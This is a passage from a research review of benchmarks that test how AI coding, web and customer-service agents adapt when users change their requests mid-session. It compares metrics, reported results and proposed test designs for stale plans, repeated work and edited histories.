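Recorded messages may not suit a new agent, so the simulated user has notes on what the original developer wanted and what prompted each follow-up. After every response, it reviews the agent's work and its own earlier messages. By default it then stays silent, but it can also ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to check something external. If it holds back a follow-up, it can still send it later.

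A language model judges the final code against a weighted list of goals, which is fixed before any agent attempts the task. The judge can inspect and run the code. An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of seven models, passing 63% of runs, and MiniMax-2.7 did worst, with 40%. The researchers also measured how much correction each agent needed:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges,

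where a nudge only hints that something may be wrong. Opus averaged 1.38 and MiniMax 2.17, and across the seven models the measure had a correlation of −0.92 with the pass rate. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that stronger agents need less intervention. It is also close to what the design guarantees, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct.

SWE-Together has no version that gives the agent each task in a single request, so its scores can't show how much the conversation lowered success. Some failures also come from the marking. Code from the original sessions passed on only 73 of the 93 tasks where the researchers could extract it, partly because the goals include things that can't be judged from code, such as explaining a change to the user.

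The simulated user also conveyed only part of what the original developer had asked for, with weighted coverage between 71% and 74% depending on the agent. Omitting a request is right if the agent has already done the work, but otherwise the judge may penalize the agent for missing a requirement it was never given. Human judges mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of comparisons, which is good evidence that it sounds real but not that it mentions every requirement.

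*VibeSWEBench* turns failed sessions into single requests that keep the developer's own corrections, so it needs no simulated user. But the agent then reads about another agent's mistakes and never has to recover from its own.

### The same history, read before any coding

In SpecPath, Wu and colleagues showed agents the whole message history before they started coding, so the agents did no work between messages. One task comes from Tracecat, an automation platform. If the program looks up a required password or key that doesn't exist, it must report an error, but if the item is optional, it must return a default or nothing. One version of the history states both rules once, while another first asks for the old behavior and then replaces it. In one run with the second version, the agent kept the old behavior for required items.

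Seven models, each in two harnesses, attempted five tasks three times per version. Average success was as follows.

| History before coding | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Requirements stated once | 78.8 |
| Requirements repeated | 75.8 |
| Requirements split over several messages | 77.7 |
| Old requirement replaced | 81.1 |
| Temporary requirement cancelled | 80.3 |

The two histories with real changes had the highest averages. Rewording the single request lowered success by 3.1 points, and adding neutral messages lowered it by 4.0, but both differences could be due to chance. The benchmark is small, but it showed no losses like those in SWE-INTERACT.

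The three repeats of each version could also show how much chance contributed to the changes in individual results mentioned earlier. If the results of direct requests differ between repeats about as often as they differ from the results with other histories, the wording has little effect on individual runs either.

### A user who changes course

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) includes a simulated user called the Mind Changer, who is supposed to reverse the overall goal, whereas none of the session tests above centres on a user who abandons an earlier request. The language model that plays this user is given the original task and its reference solution, and a second model checks each message before the agent receives it.

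In their detailed example, the agent had to fix a function in Astropy, an astronomy library, that gave wrong results for models nested inside other models. The user asked for a recursive solution, and the agent made what appears to be the correct one-line repair. The user then rejected that approach and told the agent to flatten the nested models first. After three more messages about moving and cleaning up the code, the final version passed all 15 tests.

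The user changed the method but not the goal, and the tests check only the results. An agent that kept its first repair and ignored the change would probably have passed too. The example seems to fail the necessity condition, and passing the tests isn't evidence that the agent adapted. To test whether it did, the tester would need to check whether the code flattens the models, or choose a change that alters the correct output.

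The pilot covers only 11 tasks, including this one, with one run each by Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. The model solved four tasks with the Mind Changer and three from the original request. It broke at least one working test in four tasks with the Mind Changer and in two without it. That difference of two tasks is far too small to establish Brehme and colleagues' conclusion that changing requirements lead to more such damage.

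### The change, the delay, the history or the user

The comparisons vary different things, which helps to explain why they point in different directions.

| Comparison | What differs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SpecPath: stated once or replaced | The history the agent reads before coding | 78.8% → 81.1% |
| FeatureLoop: upfront or progressive | Delayed information, more responses | 40.3% → 51.6% |
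| FeatureLoop: without or with reports | Problem reports, more attempts | 51.6% → 64.1% |
| SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8: single request or session | Delayed information, more responses, a simulated user | 50.7% → 26.7% |
| SWE-DIVE: original request or Mind Changer | A changed method, more responses, a user who knows the solution | 3 → 4 of 11 tasks |

Success fell in SWE-INTERACT but not in FeatureLoop, so delaying information isn't enough by itself to ruin a session. A likely reason for the difference is how reliably the agent receives the requirements. In FeatureLoop, a program goes through every stage and requests whatever doesn't work yet. In SWE-INTERACT, a language model selects what to mention, and the agent can submit before it has received every requirement. But the tasks and models also differ, and the estimate for Opus suggests that unstated requirements explain only part of its loss.

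The longer history remains a plausible cause, since an agent that has done more work can lose track of more and break more. The histories in SpecPath are a few messages long, while Opus 4.8 averaged 181 steps per session in SWE-INTERACT, compared with 56 for a single request.

The effect of the change itself is still unknown, because none of these comparisons isolates a requirement that the user replaces after the agent has implemented it. SWE-Shift comes closer, but with one update per run and additional checks after it. A tester could separate the causes with five versions of each task, all ending in the same specification and tests:

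- **A:** the full specification in one message;
- **B:** the same message, followed by neutral ones, so that the agent responds as often as in C, D and E;
- **C:** the requirements revealed one at a time in fixed wording;
- **D:** the same as C, except that one requirement is wrong at first and the user corrects it after the agent has implemented it;
- **E:** the same as D, but with a language model playing the user.

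If S is the success rate, then

longer history and extra responses = S(B) − S(A),
delayed information = S(C) − S(B),
the change = S(D) − S(C),
the simulated user = S(E) − S(D).

The four differences add up to the gap between a single request and a simulated session. Each version needs several runs per task. The tester also has to confirm that code built to the uncorrected requirement fails the final tests. Without that check, D would have the same flaw as the Astropy example.

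## Measuring how quickly an agent turns to the new goal

A final score shows whether the finished work fits the user's last request, but not how the agent reached that result. Suppose two agents are looking for a hotel in the old town when the user asks for one near the airport instead. The first searches near the airport at once, finds the right hotel and books the wrong dates. The second compares old-town hotels for another ten steps, repeats all its earlier searches and makes the right booking. Only the second agent passes, although the first handled the change better.

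Rana and colleagues designed AgentChangeBench to measure how quickly an agent responds to a changed goal, as well as the result. It has 315 customer-service tasks: 50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail. The simulated customers work through the lists of goals described earlier. The main models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three runs planned per task. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but they still show what the measures can and can't detect.

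### Three delays after a change

If the customer introduces a new goal at turn τ, the benchmark counts three delays from that point:

- **acknowledgement:** the turn in which the agent first acknowledges the new goal, minus τ;
- **tool:** the turn of its first tool call relevant to the new goal, minus τ;
- **outcome:** the turn in which it achieves the new goal, minus τ.

In the worked example, the customer changes the goal at turn 10. The agent acknowledges this at turn 12, makes a relevant tool call at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, so the delays are 2, 3 and 5 turns. A long first delay suggests the agent didn't notice the change. If it acknowledges the change quickly but is slow to make a relevant call, it may still be working on the old goal or asking a sensible question. A long wait between the relevant call and the outcome may only mean the new task is hard.

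The tester has to define what counts as a turn. The count here presumably includes tool calls or their outputs, because the change at turn 10 is a customer message, and if customer and agent alternated, turn 12 would be the customer's too. In that case, an agent that looks up two records before replying seems slower than one that agrees immediately and does nothing.

If an event never happens in a run, its delay is infinite. Averaging only the finite delays would make an agent look faster if its slowest runs failed altogether. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem for web agents by using a success curve that keeps failed runs in the denominator. In their tests, the curves rose until about ten actions after the message and then levelled off.

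### What counted as recovery

The table shows results for the newly written tasks, which are all of the banking tasks and some of the airline and retail tasks. The other airline and retail tasks are adapted from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. All figures are percentages.

| Tasks | Model | Success score | Changes "recovered" | Transferred to a person | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
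| Airline | GPT-4o | 59.5 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 13.5 |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9 | 79.2 | 19.8 | 24.1 |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | not measured | not measured | 17.6 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 50.7 | 88.0 | 12.0 | 89.1 |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.6 | 91.8 | 6.7 | 75.9 |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 53.5 | 45.1 | 66.5 |
| Banking | GPT-4o | 51.3 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 61.5 |
| Banking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5 | 58.5 | 40.1 | 71.8 |
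| Banking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9 | 57.7 | 41.5 | 58.7 |

On the airline and banking tasks, GPT-4o recovered from more goal changes than Claude but had a lower success score. This is because an agent counts as recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a person. It doesn't have to achieve the goal or even make a relevant tool call, so an agent that replies "I can help with your baggage" counts as recovered even if it never opens the reservation.

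The recovery rate mostly measures how rarely an agent transfers the customer. In all 14 combinations of model and task set with figures, recoveries and transfers together account for at least 96% of the goal changes, so agents almost never continued the conversation without acknowledging the new goal. Claude's recovery rate on the airline tasks is lower than GPT-4o's because Claude transferred the customer after about 20 of 101 changes, while GPT-4o did so after 7 of 90.

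Transferring the customer isn't always a mistake. In the sample banking run described earlier, none of the agent's tools can look up the wire transfer limits, so it transfers the customer, as many banks would want. A tester should count necessary and unnecessary transfers separately.

The benchmark's detailed results are safer to quote than its abstract or summary table. The abstract gives Gemini a recovery rate of 48.6% on airline tasks, but the appendix has no such figure for the new tasks, and Rana and colleagues write there that they lacked the credits to measure it. The summary table also lists Claude's score on the older retail tasks, 79.6%, as its score on the new ones.

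### Acknowledging a change without making it

An agent can acknowledge a change and still not act on it. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) interrupted four voice assistants while they were speaking. In one example, the user mentions a caffeine restriction, and the assistant acknowledges it but still recommends a drink with caffeine. Modi and colleagues use the term "contextual inertia" for failures in which the assistant doesn't change its response to fit the new information, or changes it wrongly, often despite acknowledging the information. These made up 182 of the 527 failures.

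In another 131 failures, the assistant made the opposite mistake, answering only the interruption and abandoning the original request even though the user still wanted it. An agent that drops everything could have the shortest delay, so a tester who measures speed also has to check whether the agent kept what it should have. In most of the remaining failures, the assistant forgot an earlier requirement after the interruption.

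The four models each failed in 51.5% to 83.5% of 200 conversations, but these conversations were not typical, because each became a candidate only after a classifier had flagged a failure by one of the models. In a control with 48 of the conversations, the assistant could finish speaking before it received the same information, and failures across the four models fell from 92 to 55. Some of that drop would probably have occurred in any rerun, because the researchers had selected conversations with failures.

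### Points for the old goal

AgentChangeBench's success score is a weighted average of three parts:

success = 0.25 × information + 0.45 × actions + 0.30 × assertions.

The first part is the share of required facts that the agent tells the customer, the second covers the required tool calls, and the third is the share of statements about the agent's behavior that are true. The researchers give the tool calls the most weight because they change the customer's records.

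Partial credit can hide a complete failure to change goals. In the banking task with the locked card and the disputed charge, the two required actions are verifying the customer's identity and unlocking the card, so neither concerns the dispute. Of the four assertions, three hold for an agent that unlocks the card and does nothing else. If the items in each part count equally, such an agent scores

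0.25 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.675,

even if it states none of the required facts. That is higher than GPT-4o's average on the new airline tasks.

A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the agent completed 60% of the tasks. Rana and colleagues also report pass^k, which counts only complete successes in repeated runs. On the new airline and retail tasks, pass^k often fell to zero for GPT-4o and Gemini while their success scores stayed between about 40% and 60%. The choice of weights doesn't explain Claude's lead over GPT-4o on the new airline tasks, because Claude did better on all three parts.

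The paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of the information part of the score. In one, GPT-4o-mini judges the relevance, clarity and helpfulness of the conversation, while the other describes a check that the agent repeats values returned by its tools. Anyone reproducing the score needs to know which method was used.

The score also can't show how much the goal change itself lowered performance. The published tables compare older tasks with new ones, but both sets contain goal changes. Rana and colleagues conclude that the new tasks are harder, yet Claude scored higher on the new airline tasks (69.9%) than on the older ones (60.4%).

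### Deciding when the goal changed

A language-model judge reads each transcript after the run and marks where the goal changed and when the agent responded. It found 50 changes in GPT-4o's conversations on the new retail tasks and 134 in Claude's. The customer may have moved to a new goal less often with GPT-4o, because the script ties some changes to the agent's progress. The customer may also have stated both goals at once, as in the sample run, or the judge may have missed some changes. Whatever the cause, the two agents' recovery rates are based on different sets of changes, and changes that never happened don't lower an agent's rate.

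The simulator could record each change when it sends the message. The judge would then only have to interpret the agent's response, and the tester could report undelivered changes separately.

Rana and colleagues note that their customers often state a new goal openly, so an agent that simply answers the latest message will acknowledge it. This probably helps explain why so few changes went unacknowledged. The result provides little evidence about how agents respond when customers only hint at a new goal.

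### Repeated calls that are not waste

AgentChangeBench counts a tool call as redundant if it exactly repeats another within three turns, or if it exceeds a limit of two calls to the same function. The first rule catches an agent that requests the same list of transactions twice in a row, but it can also penalize an agent for rereading an order to check that it changed the delivery address correctly. The second rule can penalize an agent for helping a customer with three orders, because the agent has to call the order lookup once for each order number.

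After a change, an agent may need to repeat a lookup. SWE-Shift, for example, requires this when information the agent has already read goes out of date. None of the 17 systems Huang and colleagues tested had any paired success in those scenarios. Penalizing every repeated lookup would discourage necessary ones too.

The highest redundancy figure is also doubtful. The benchmark counts 591 of GPT-4o's 663 calls on the new retail tasks, or 89.1%, as redundant. Running 50 tasks three times each would give 150 runs. The first call in a run can't repeat an earlier one, so if every run had at least one call, at most 513 calls, or 77%, could be redundant. The published rate adds the separate rates for the two rules, so it may count some calls twice. There may also have been fewer runs than planned.

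*IACM-RL* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader rule that counts any call repeating an earlier one in the same conversation, as well as calls to tools that don't exist. It catches an agent that returns to an old search ten turns later, but it has no exception for useful checks either. A fairer rule would count a repeated lookup only if the agent still had the earlier result and that result couldn't have changed since.

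Even unnecessary repetition can be worth its cost. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* compares eight ways of recovering from failed tool calls, and *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies cases in which repeating work saves energy for each goal achieved. The same calculation would suit changed requests:

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs.

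If an agent uses 100,000 tokens per run and succeeds in 40% of runs, it uses an average of 250,000 tokens per success. If another agent repeats more work and uses 150,000 tokens per run, but succeeds in 75% of runs, it averages only 200,000 per success.

### Acting on the old goal

AgentChangeBench does not directly count what an agent does for the old goal after the change. For revisions, Zhu and colleagues measure the share of revised turns in which the agent uses a value the user has replaced. In one example, a user sets an alarm for 7:00 and then changes it to 6:30. The agent has used the old value if its next call still contains 7:00, which a program can check without a judge.

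Their accuracy score is less suitable because it gives half the credit for calling the right tool and half for also getting every argument right. An agent that ignores the user and sets the alarm for 7:00 again still earns half the credit.

For Drift-Bench++, Zhang and colleagues look at the final answer instead. If an agent fails after a change, they check whether its answer would have passed under the previous goal. They also count the turns until the first accepted answer, but only in successful runs. The table shows results for three agents, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a simulated online shop.

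| Agent | Turns to an accepted answer | Average score after a change (%) | Failures that fit the old goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't ask questions | 4.2 | 45.9 | 9.7 |
| Tracks which parts of the request are uncertain | 4.8 | 40.8 | 4.4 |
| Learns how to ask from earlier tasks | 10.1 | 53.3 | 8.1 |

The slowest agent had the highest score. The simulated users don't fully announce their changes of goal, so an agent can benefit from using turns to ask questions. The agent whose failures were least likely to match the old goal had the lowest score, because it failed more often in other ways.

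The last column probably understates how often old plans cause trouble, because an answer counts only if it meets the old request completely. An order with the new color and the old size may fit neither request and so not be counted. For the same reason, a tester should examine the agent's actions as well as its answer.

### What to record

The delay should be measured from when the model receives the message with the new goal. Runs in which the agent never reaches that goal should stay in the results as "not reached". Measuring repeated work and cost also requires an uninterrupted run for comparison, because agents repeat lookups even when nobody interrupts them.

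To measure lost work, the tester has to list beforehand what should survive the change. Conditional retention shows only whether the agent still succeeds, not which work it lost. The annotators for Zhu and colleagues checked that every argument the user had not changed stayed the same in the new call. A program could also make this check. The table applies these measures to the hotel test.

| Record | In the hotel test | Error it catches |
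|---|---|---|
| Final success | Whether the booking meets every current requirement | The agent acknowledges the change but delivers the wrong result |
| Action on the old goal | Old-town searches or bookings the agent chooses after receiving the change | The agent continues with a stale plan, even if it later corrects itself |
| Delay | Actions until the first airport search and until the correct booking | The agent succeeds only after a long detour |
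| Repeated work | Identical lookups when the earlier result is still available and valid | The agent starts over or gets stuck in a loop |
| Valid work lost | Changes to the dates, price limit or number of guests | The agent follows the new message and forgets the rest |
| Cost | Tokens, time and extra user messages after the change, per successful run | The agent succeeds only with excessive computation or help |

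## Why old plans survive and what helps

Suppose the hotel agent ends up with a room in the old town after the user has asked for one near the airport. It may have lost track of the request, in which case it would still answer "the old town" if asked where the user wants to stay. It may answer "near the airport" but still choose from the old shortlist, because the conversation is full of old-town results. Or it may book the right hotel near the airport without cancelling the old-town room it had already booked.

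These failures need different remedies. Reminding an agent of the request helps if the agent has lost track of it, but doesn't cancel a booking the agent has already made.

### Asking the agent what the user wants

Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state the user's current request after every message in their GSM8K conversations. A judge model compared each statement with the true request. The table gives the percentage of statements the judge accepted.

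| Kind of change | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 99 | 98 |
| Revision | 98 | 96 |
| Task switch | 89 | 82 |

At least in these easy problems, GPT 5.1 nearly always stated the request correctly after a reveal or a revision. In conversations with two task switches, it stated 82% of requests correctly but solved 87% of the problems. Either some of the statements marked wrong were good enough to solve the problem, or some of the errors concerned earlier requests, which don't count towards the final score. The tracking score is therefore a rough guide, and subtracting it from the accuracy would not show how many failures came from losing track of the request.

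Asking the agent what the user wants can also help it, because it has to put the request into words. A tester can avoid this by saving the run after the change, asking one copy the question and letting another continue undisturbed. If the first copy describes the request wrongly, the agent has probably lost track of it. If the first copy describes it correctly but the second still fails, the tester has to look at what the agent did.

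### Reminding the agent of the request

Tack and colleagues also tried two reminders, this time with GPT 5.5 on BIRD-SQL. The first is an instruction to reread the conversation and list the conditions that apply before answering. The second supplies the correct list. In their example, the user's latest request is only for a count instead of a list. The second reminder adds that the count concerns female customers born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov.

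Both reminders helped. After two task switches, the full reminder raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the user asked everything in a single message. Tack and colleagues attribute the remaining five-point gap to the difficulty of acting on a known request when the conversation contains conflicting details, but a gap that small is weak evidence for this. The ten-point gain also doesn't show that the model had lost track of the request in every case the reminder fixed. The reminder puts the request directly before the answer, which could also help a model that knew the request but would otherwise have followed older text.

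A larger gap remained in the IntentFlux experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B on 125 tasks whose requirements changed during the conversation, and tried several ways of managing the conversation history.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation as it was | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary of the history | 0.354 |
| A history compacted in two phases | 0.392 |
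| The history and a maintained list of current requirements | 0.467 |
| The history and the true final request | 0.549 |
| The final request alone, in one message | 0.778 |

Adding the true request closed 44% of the gap between the first and last rows. The old requirements and the model's earlier answers to them are the most likely cause of the remaining 56%. The model had just received the true request, so ignorance of it can't explain the rest, and the control with neutral messages rules out length as the main cause.

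Summaries didn't reliably help, probably because a summary can contain both the old value and its replacement, or preserve a conclusion that the model drew from a requirement the user has since withdrawn. Zhang and colleagues' own system, StateForge, addresses both problems. After each message, a tracker model updates a list of current requirements and deletes any conclusions that depended on an old requirement. The harness inserts this list just before the user's latest message.

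StateForge's gain of 0.100 is unlikely to be chance, but the list may not have caused it. Simpler recaps given the same number of model calls and tokens showed no clear difference from the full system. A developer could therefore try a plain restatement first. The tracker doesn't need to be large, since a model with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion.

Some of the errors also had little to do with following old requirements. Agents often correctly left withdrawn requirements out of their answers. When a requirement was replaced in a tool-use task, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong argument of the call.

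### Responding to a change and still failing

For the website benchmark DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues used a judge model to check whether an agent's next few actions fitted each revision. By this measure, they did for 67% to 69% of revisions, depending on the agent. The researchers then compared this first response with the share of the revised requirements that the agent eventually met.

| Agent | Requirements met after a fitting response (%) | Requirements met otherwise (%) |
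|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 68.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.7 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.9 | 57.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7 | 62.8 |

A good first response made a noticeable difference only for GPT-6.1 Sol. In one failed run, an agent correctly worked out that a condition now allowed a cheaper option, then chose a more expensive one. The table shows that an agent can react sensibly to a change and still fail the revised requirement. It doesn't show how often an old plan caused the failure, because an agent can also fail for other reasons, such as running out of steps.

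Work from the old request can also remain in the environment, as the old starting point did in the map form in Zou and colleagues' Randyland example. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case in SWE-Shift, in which GPT-5.6 Sol learned that its repair of the Bytes library had been cancelled after an external service had already acted on it. The agent reversed the service's action, confirmed the reversal and stopped. It did not touch the project's code, where the verifier found edits that should have been removed.

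### Which finished work to keep

To avoid starting over, Chowdhury proposes keeping each finished step's result, patching it with little extra work, or discarding it, depending on what the step used.

In the hotel example, suppose the agent first searches the whole city, then filters the results by location, and then filters the remaining hotels by rating. It has not yet ranked the hotels that are left.

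| Step | "Also check the reviews" | "Never mind the fancy options" | "I'd rather be near the airport" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the city | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Filter by location | Keep | Keep | Discard and redo |
| Filter by rating | Keep | Drop the filter | Discard and redo |
| Rank the hotels (pending) | Add a review check | Patch it to use the wider list | Wait for the new list |

In the last column, the rating filter's output has to go along with the location filter's output that fed it.

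To write the rule formally, let P(n) be the requirements that step n used directly, and let Δ be the requirements that the message changed. Then

keep n if P(n) ∩ Δ = ∅ and the agent keeps every step that fed n.

A program can apply this test to each step in order. If a step fails, every later step that used its output also fails. The agent has to patch or redo each step that fails.

Chowdhury proves that the second half of the rule is indispensable. Consider a judge that knows which requirement a step used and whether the user changed it, but not whether the step's inputs are still valid. No fixed rule for such a judge can always avoid reusing bad results and also always avoid unnecessary work. Two cases are enough for the proof. In both, the agent has filtered hotels by rating, and the user then changes only the location:

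- In one case, the filter's input was the site's list of top-rated hotels in the whole city. The location played no part in making that list, so the filtered result is still valid.
- In the other, the input was a list of hotels in the old town. The filtered result is now stale.

In both cases, the judge learns only that the step used the rating and that the rating hasn't changed, so it has to give the same verdict. "Keep" reuses a stale result in the old-town case, while "discard" or "patch" wastes effort in the city-wide case. A more capable model would have the same problem, because its input doesn't include the fact that distinguishes the two cases. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since the judge would sometimes be wrong in at least one of them.

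### One classification or a judgement at every step

Chowdhury asks a language model only what kind of change the user made, and a program then works out the consequences from recorded dependencies. He compared this method with judging each step separately, using 188 artificial plans. The table gives the share of the possible savings that each method achieved, with the number of stale results it reused in brackets.

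| Model | Judges each step alone | Also knows whether the inputs are valid | Classifies the change once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

The judges in the middle column had all the information that the theorem requires and still did poorly, so missing information was only part of the problem. The models also made mistakes when they had to apply the rule repeatedly.

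On CostBench, a set of travel-planning tasks in which tool calls have prices, the best possible reuse, with a correct decision about every step, cost an average of 67.95 per task, 43% less than the 119.15 for starting again. With paraphrased messages, GPT-4o achieved about 90% of the possible savings with a single classification and 44% with step-by-step judgements, though the latter never reused a stale result. Keeping everything cost little but gave the right answer in only 67% of cases.

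Step-by-step judgement did better on 150 revisions from STT-Arena, whose tasks are checklists of conditions that a program can test. GPT-4o judged each item separately and achieved 98.5% of the possible savings, with one stale result reused. Each revision changed one item on the list, so the model probably had few dependencies to follow. A single classification should have the greatest advantage over step-by-step judgement when later steps build on earlier ones.

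The comparison also favors the single classification, because the program that completes it has perfect records. In practice, someone has to make those records, and they may be incomplete. If the agent typed "old town" into the first search box but the harness recorded only the city and the dates, the program would keep search results that it should throw away. Chowdhury suggests treating a step with unknown dependencies as if it depended on everything, which is safe but reduces the savings.

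The method also assumes that no tool call is still running and that discarding a call's result undoes the call, but a hotel booking remains in place even if its result is discarded. The changes in the tests came from templates or paraphrases, not from real users, and the three models that judged them are old. A real user might also change the location and the price limit in one message, or leave it unclear which of them they mean.

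### Removing the old context

If the old conversation misleads the agent, a developer could delete it. Zhang and colleagues tested this for DynaRev with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Whenever the user revised the request, the harness could rewrite the accumulated instructions as one current request, clear the interaction history, or also return the browser to its starting state. The score is the average share of requirements the agent met.

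| What the harness did at each revision | Score | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| Rewrote the request | 0.718 | 44.9 |
| Cleared the history | 0.648 | 53.6 |
| Cleared the history and rewrote the request | 0.663 | 52.8 |
| Cleared the history and reset the browser | 0.586 | 59.7 |
| Did all three | 0.525 | 61.5 |

Rewriting the request worked best and saved steps. Clearing the history didn't help by itself, and it reduced the benefit of rewriting, perhaps because the agent lost useful notes about pages it had visited. Resetting the browser did the most harm because the agent had to find its way back within the same 100-step limit. These results come from one model on part of the benchmark, so methods with close scores could easily rank differently in another test.

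Huang and colleagues found more benefit in removing history from coding agents. They gave five of their 17 systems three kinds of help, each added to the last: a notice that something had changed, a refreshed view of the current state, and removal of the conversation from before the change. Together these raised paired success by 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points. Removing the history gave the largest increase in four of the five systems, including 5.50 points for MiniMax-M2.7. In the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, the refreshed state added slightly more (2.89 points) than the removal (2.63).

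A state refresh addresses the problem of an agent relying on outdated information. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives the example of a small shop. An agent reads in a configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free, and someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent says that it doesn't qualify, because the old reading is still in its history. Deleting that reading is safe if the agent then opens the file again. Otherwise, it would have to guess.

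In SWE-Shift, the harness removed the old conversation only after the agent had a notice of the change and a view of the current state, so the result doesn't show that removing history would help without them. In DynaRev, removing history without them didn't help.

Even with all three kinds of help, paired success was only 10.89% to 17.54%. The published scores also imply that the five systems included none of the four strongest, whose scores had the most room to fall after late changes. The figures cover all 12 families of change, so the benefit for changed instructions alone could be larger or smaller.

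More computation helped less than better context. Huang and colleagues varied the limit for each continuation from 500,000 to 16 million tokens. Each doubling up to four million added 0.79 to 2.67 points, but going from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3. With 16 million tokens, the best of the same five systems reached 11.98%. Most of the failures therefore don't come from agents running out of tokens.

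Chowdhury reports the largest effect of a fresh context. In 120 STT-Arena runs with GPT-5, agents that kept both the altered environment and the full message history passed 11% of the time, no more often than agents that started again. Agents that kept the environment but received a new context containing only what they had done and what remained passed 52% of the time. They also used 41% fewer tool calls, though that comparison covers only the 12 tasks that succeeded both ways.

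Besides having their history removed, the agents received an accurate list of unfinished work, so either change, or both, could explain this gain. The restarted agents passed only 11%, so if they also began with an empty history, a clean context alone helped very little. To separate the two effects, a tester needs four versions run from the same saved environment: the history with and without the list, and an empty context with and without it. Chowdhury's test lacks the version that keeps the history and adds the list. The closest equivalent in DynaRev, a rewritten request with the history left in place, had the best score.

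### When a cleaner history makes things worse

A harness that shortens or repairs an agent's history also determines what the agent will believe about its own past actions. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the history is wrong. They used 319 saved states in which an agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and had already entered a wrong value. GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every state with each of four versions of the history. The score was the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that held the right value at the end.

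| History | Correct squares (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1 |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6 |
| Unedited, plus a true note giving the mistake and the right value | 65.8 |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7 |

The wrong value stayed in the grid in all four versions. The true note and the rewritten history both contained the right value, but the note helped and the rewriting hurt. An agent that reads it has already entered the right value has little reason to go back and check. But that can't be the whole explanation, because almost two-thirds of the loss occurred in squares that the rewriting didn't mention. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part of the loss.

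A note helps only if it contains the correction. In a separate experiment, a note that gave only the right value raised the score by 11.7 points, while one that identified the mistake without correcting it had no clear effect. A developer often can't supply the right value after an agent's mistake, but doing so is easier after an instruction change because the user has just said what should replace the old detail.

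The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent after it had changed a database, then independently varied whether the history reported success or failure and whether the change was actually in the database. The table shows how often GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the whole task from there.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present |
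|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| History reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The agents did better when the history was true. When it falsely reported a success, performance fell by 17 points, probably because agents carried on without a step they needed. A falsely reported failure lowered performance by ten points, partly because agents repeated work, which in a hotel test would mean booking a second room. In tasks where the original step had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false failure, compared with 4% when the history truthfully reported success. For GPT 5.5 the figures were 19% and 11%.

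The pattern held clearly for six of the eight models tested. Truth alone doesn't explain it, though, because the messages also differed in content. The failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a confirmation. In the grid experiment, the note also came from the user and implied that work remained, whereas the rewritten entry looked like the agent's own finished action. Most of the grid runs used all 24 of their steps, which may have affected the size of the differences.

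### What to remove and what to leave

These results conflict less than the title of Pakhomov and colleagues' study might suggest. Pakhomov and colleagues falsified one entry in an otherwise intact history. Huang and colleagues removed the old conversation but first gave the agent a current view of the state, and Chowdhury gave it a list of completed and remaining work. None of these researchers removed a true record of an action and left the agent with no other way to learn of it, although a careless summary could easily do that.

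A reset should therefore help when the old material is plans, shortlists and superseded requests, and the agent can see the current state. It will probably do harm when it hides something the agent has changed and can't easily look up. The AppWorld results apply most directly when a harness compresses a long history, retries a failed call or hands the task to another agent, because each of these can turn an uncertain outcome into a false report of success or failure.

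For the hotel agent, suppose the user asks for the airport after the agent has booked in the old town. The evidence favours the following order:

1. Have the harness read the booking site, including the current filters and any existing reservations.
2. Write out the current request in full: near the airport, under €150 a night, two people, 12 to 14 May.
3. Record the old booking as it stands: "Old-town room booked, not yet cancelled."
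4. Mark which search results are still valid, and discard those that depended on the old location.
5. Only then remove the old messages and plans, if the history is long enough to be a distraction.

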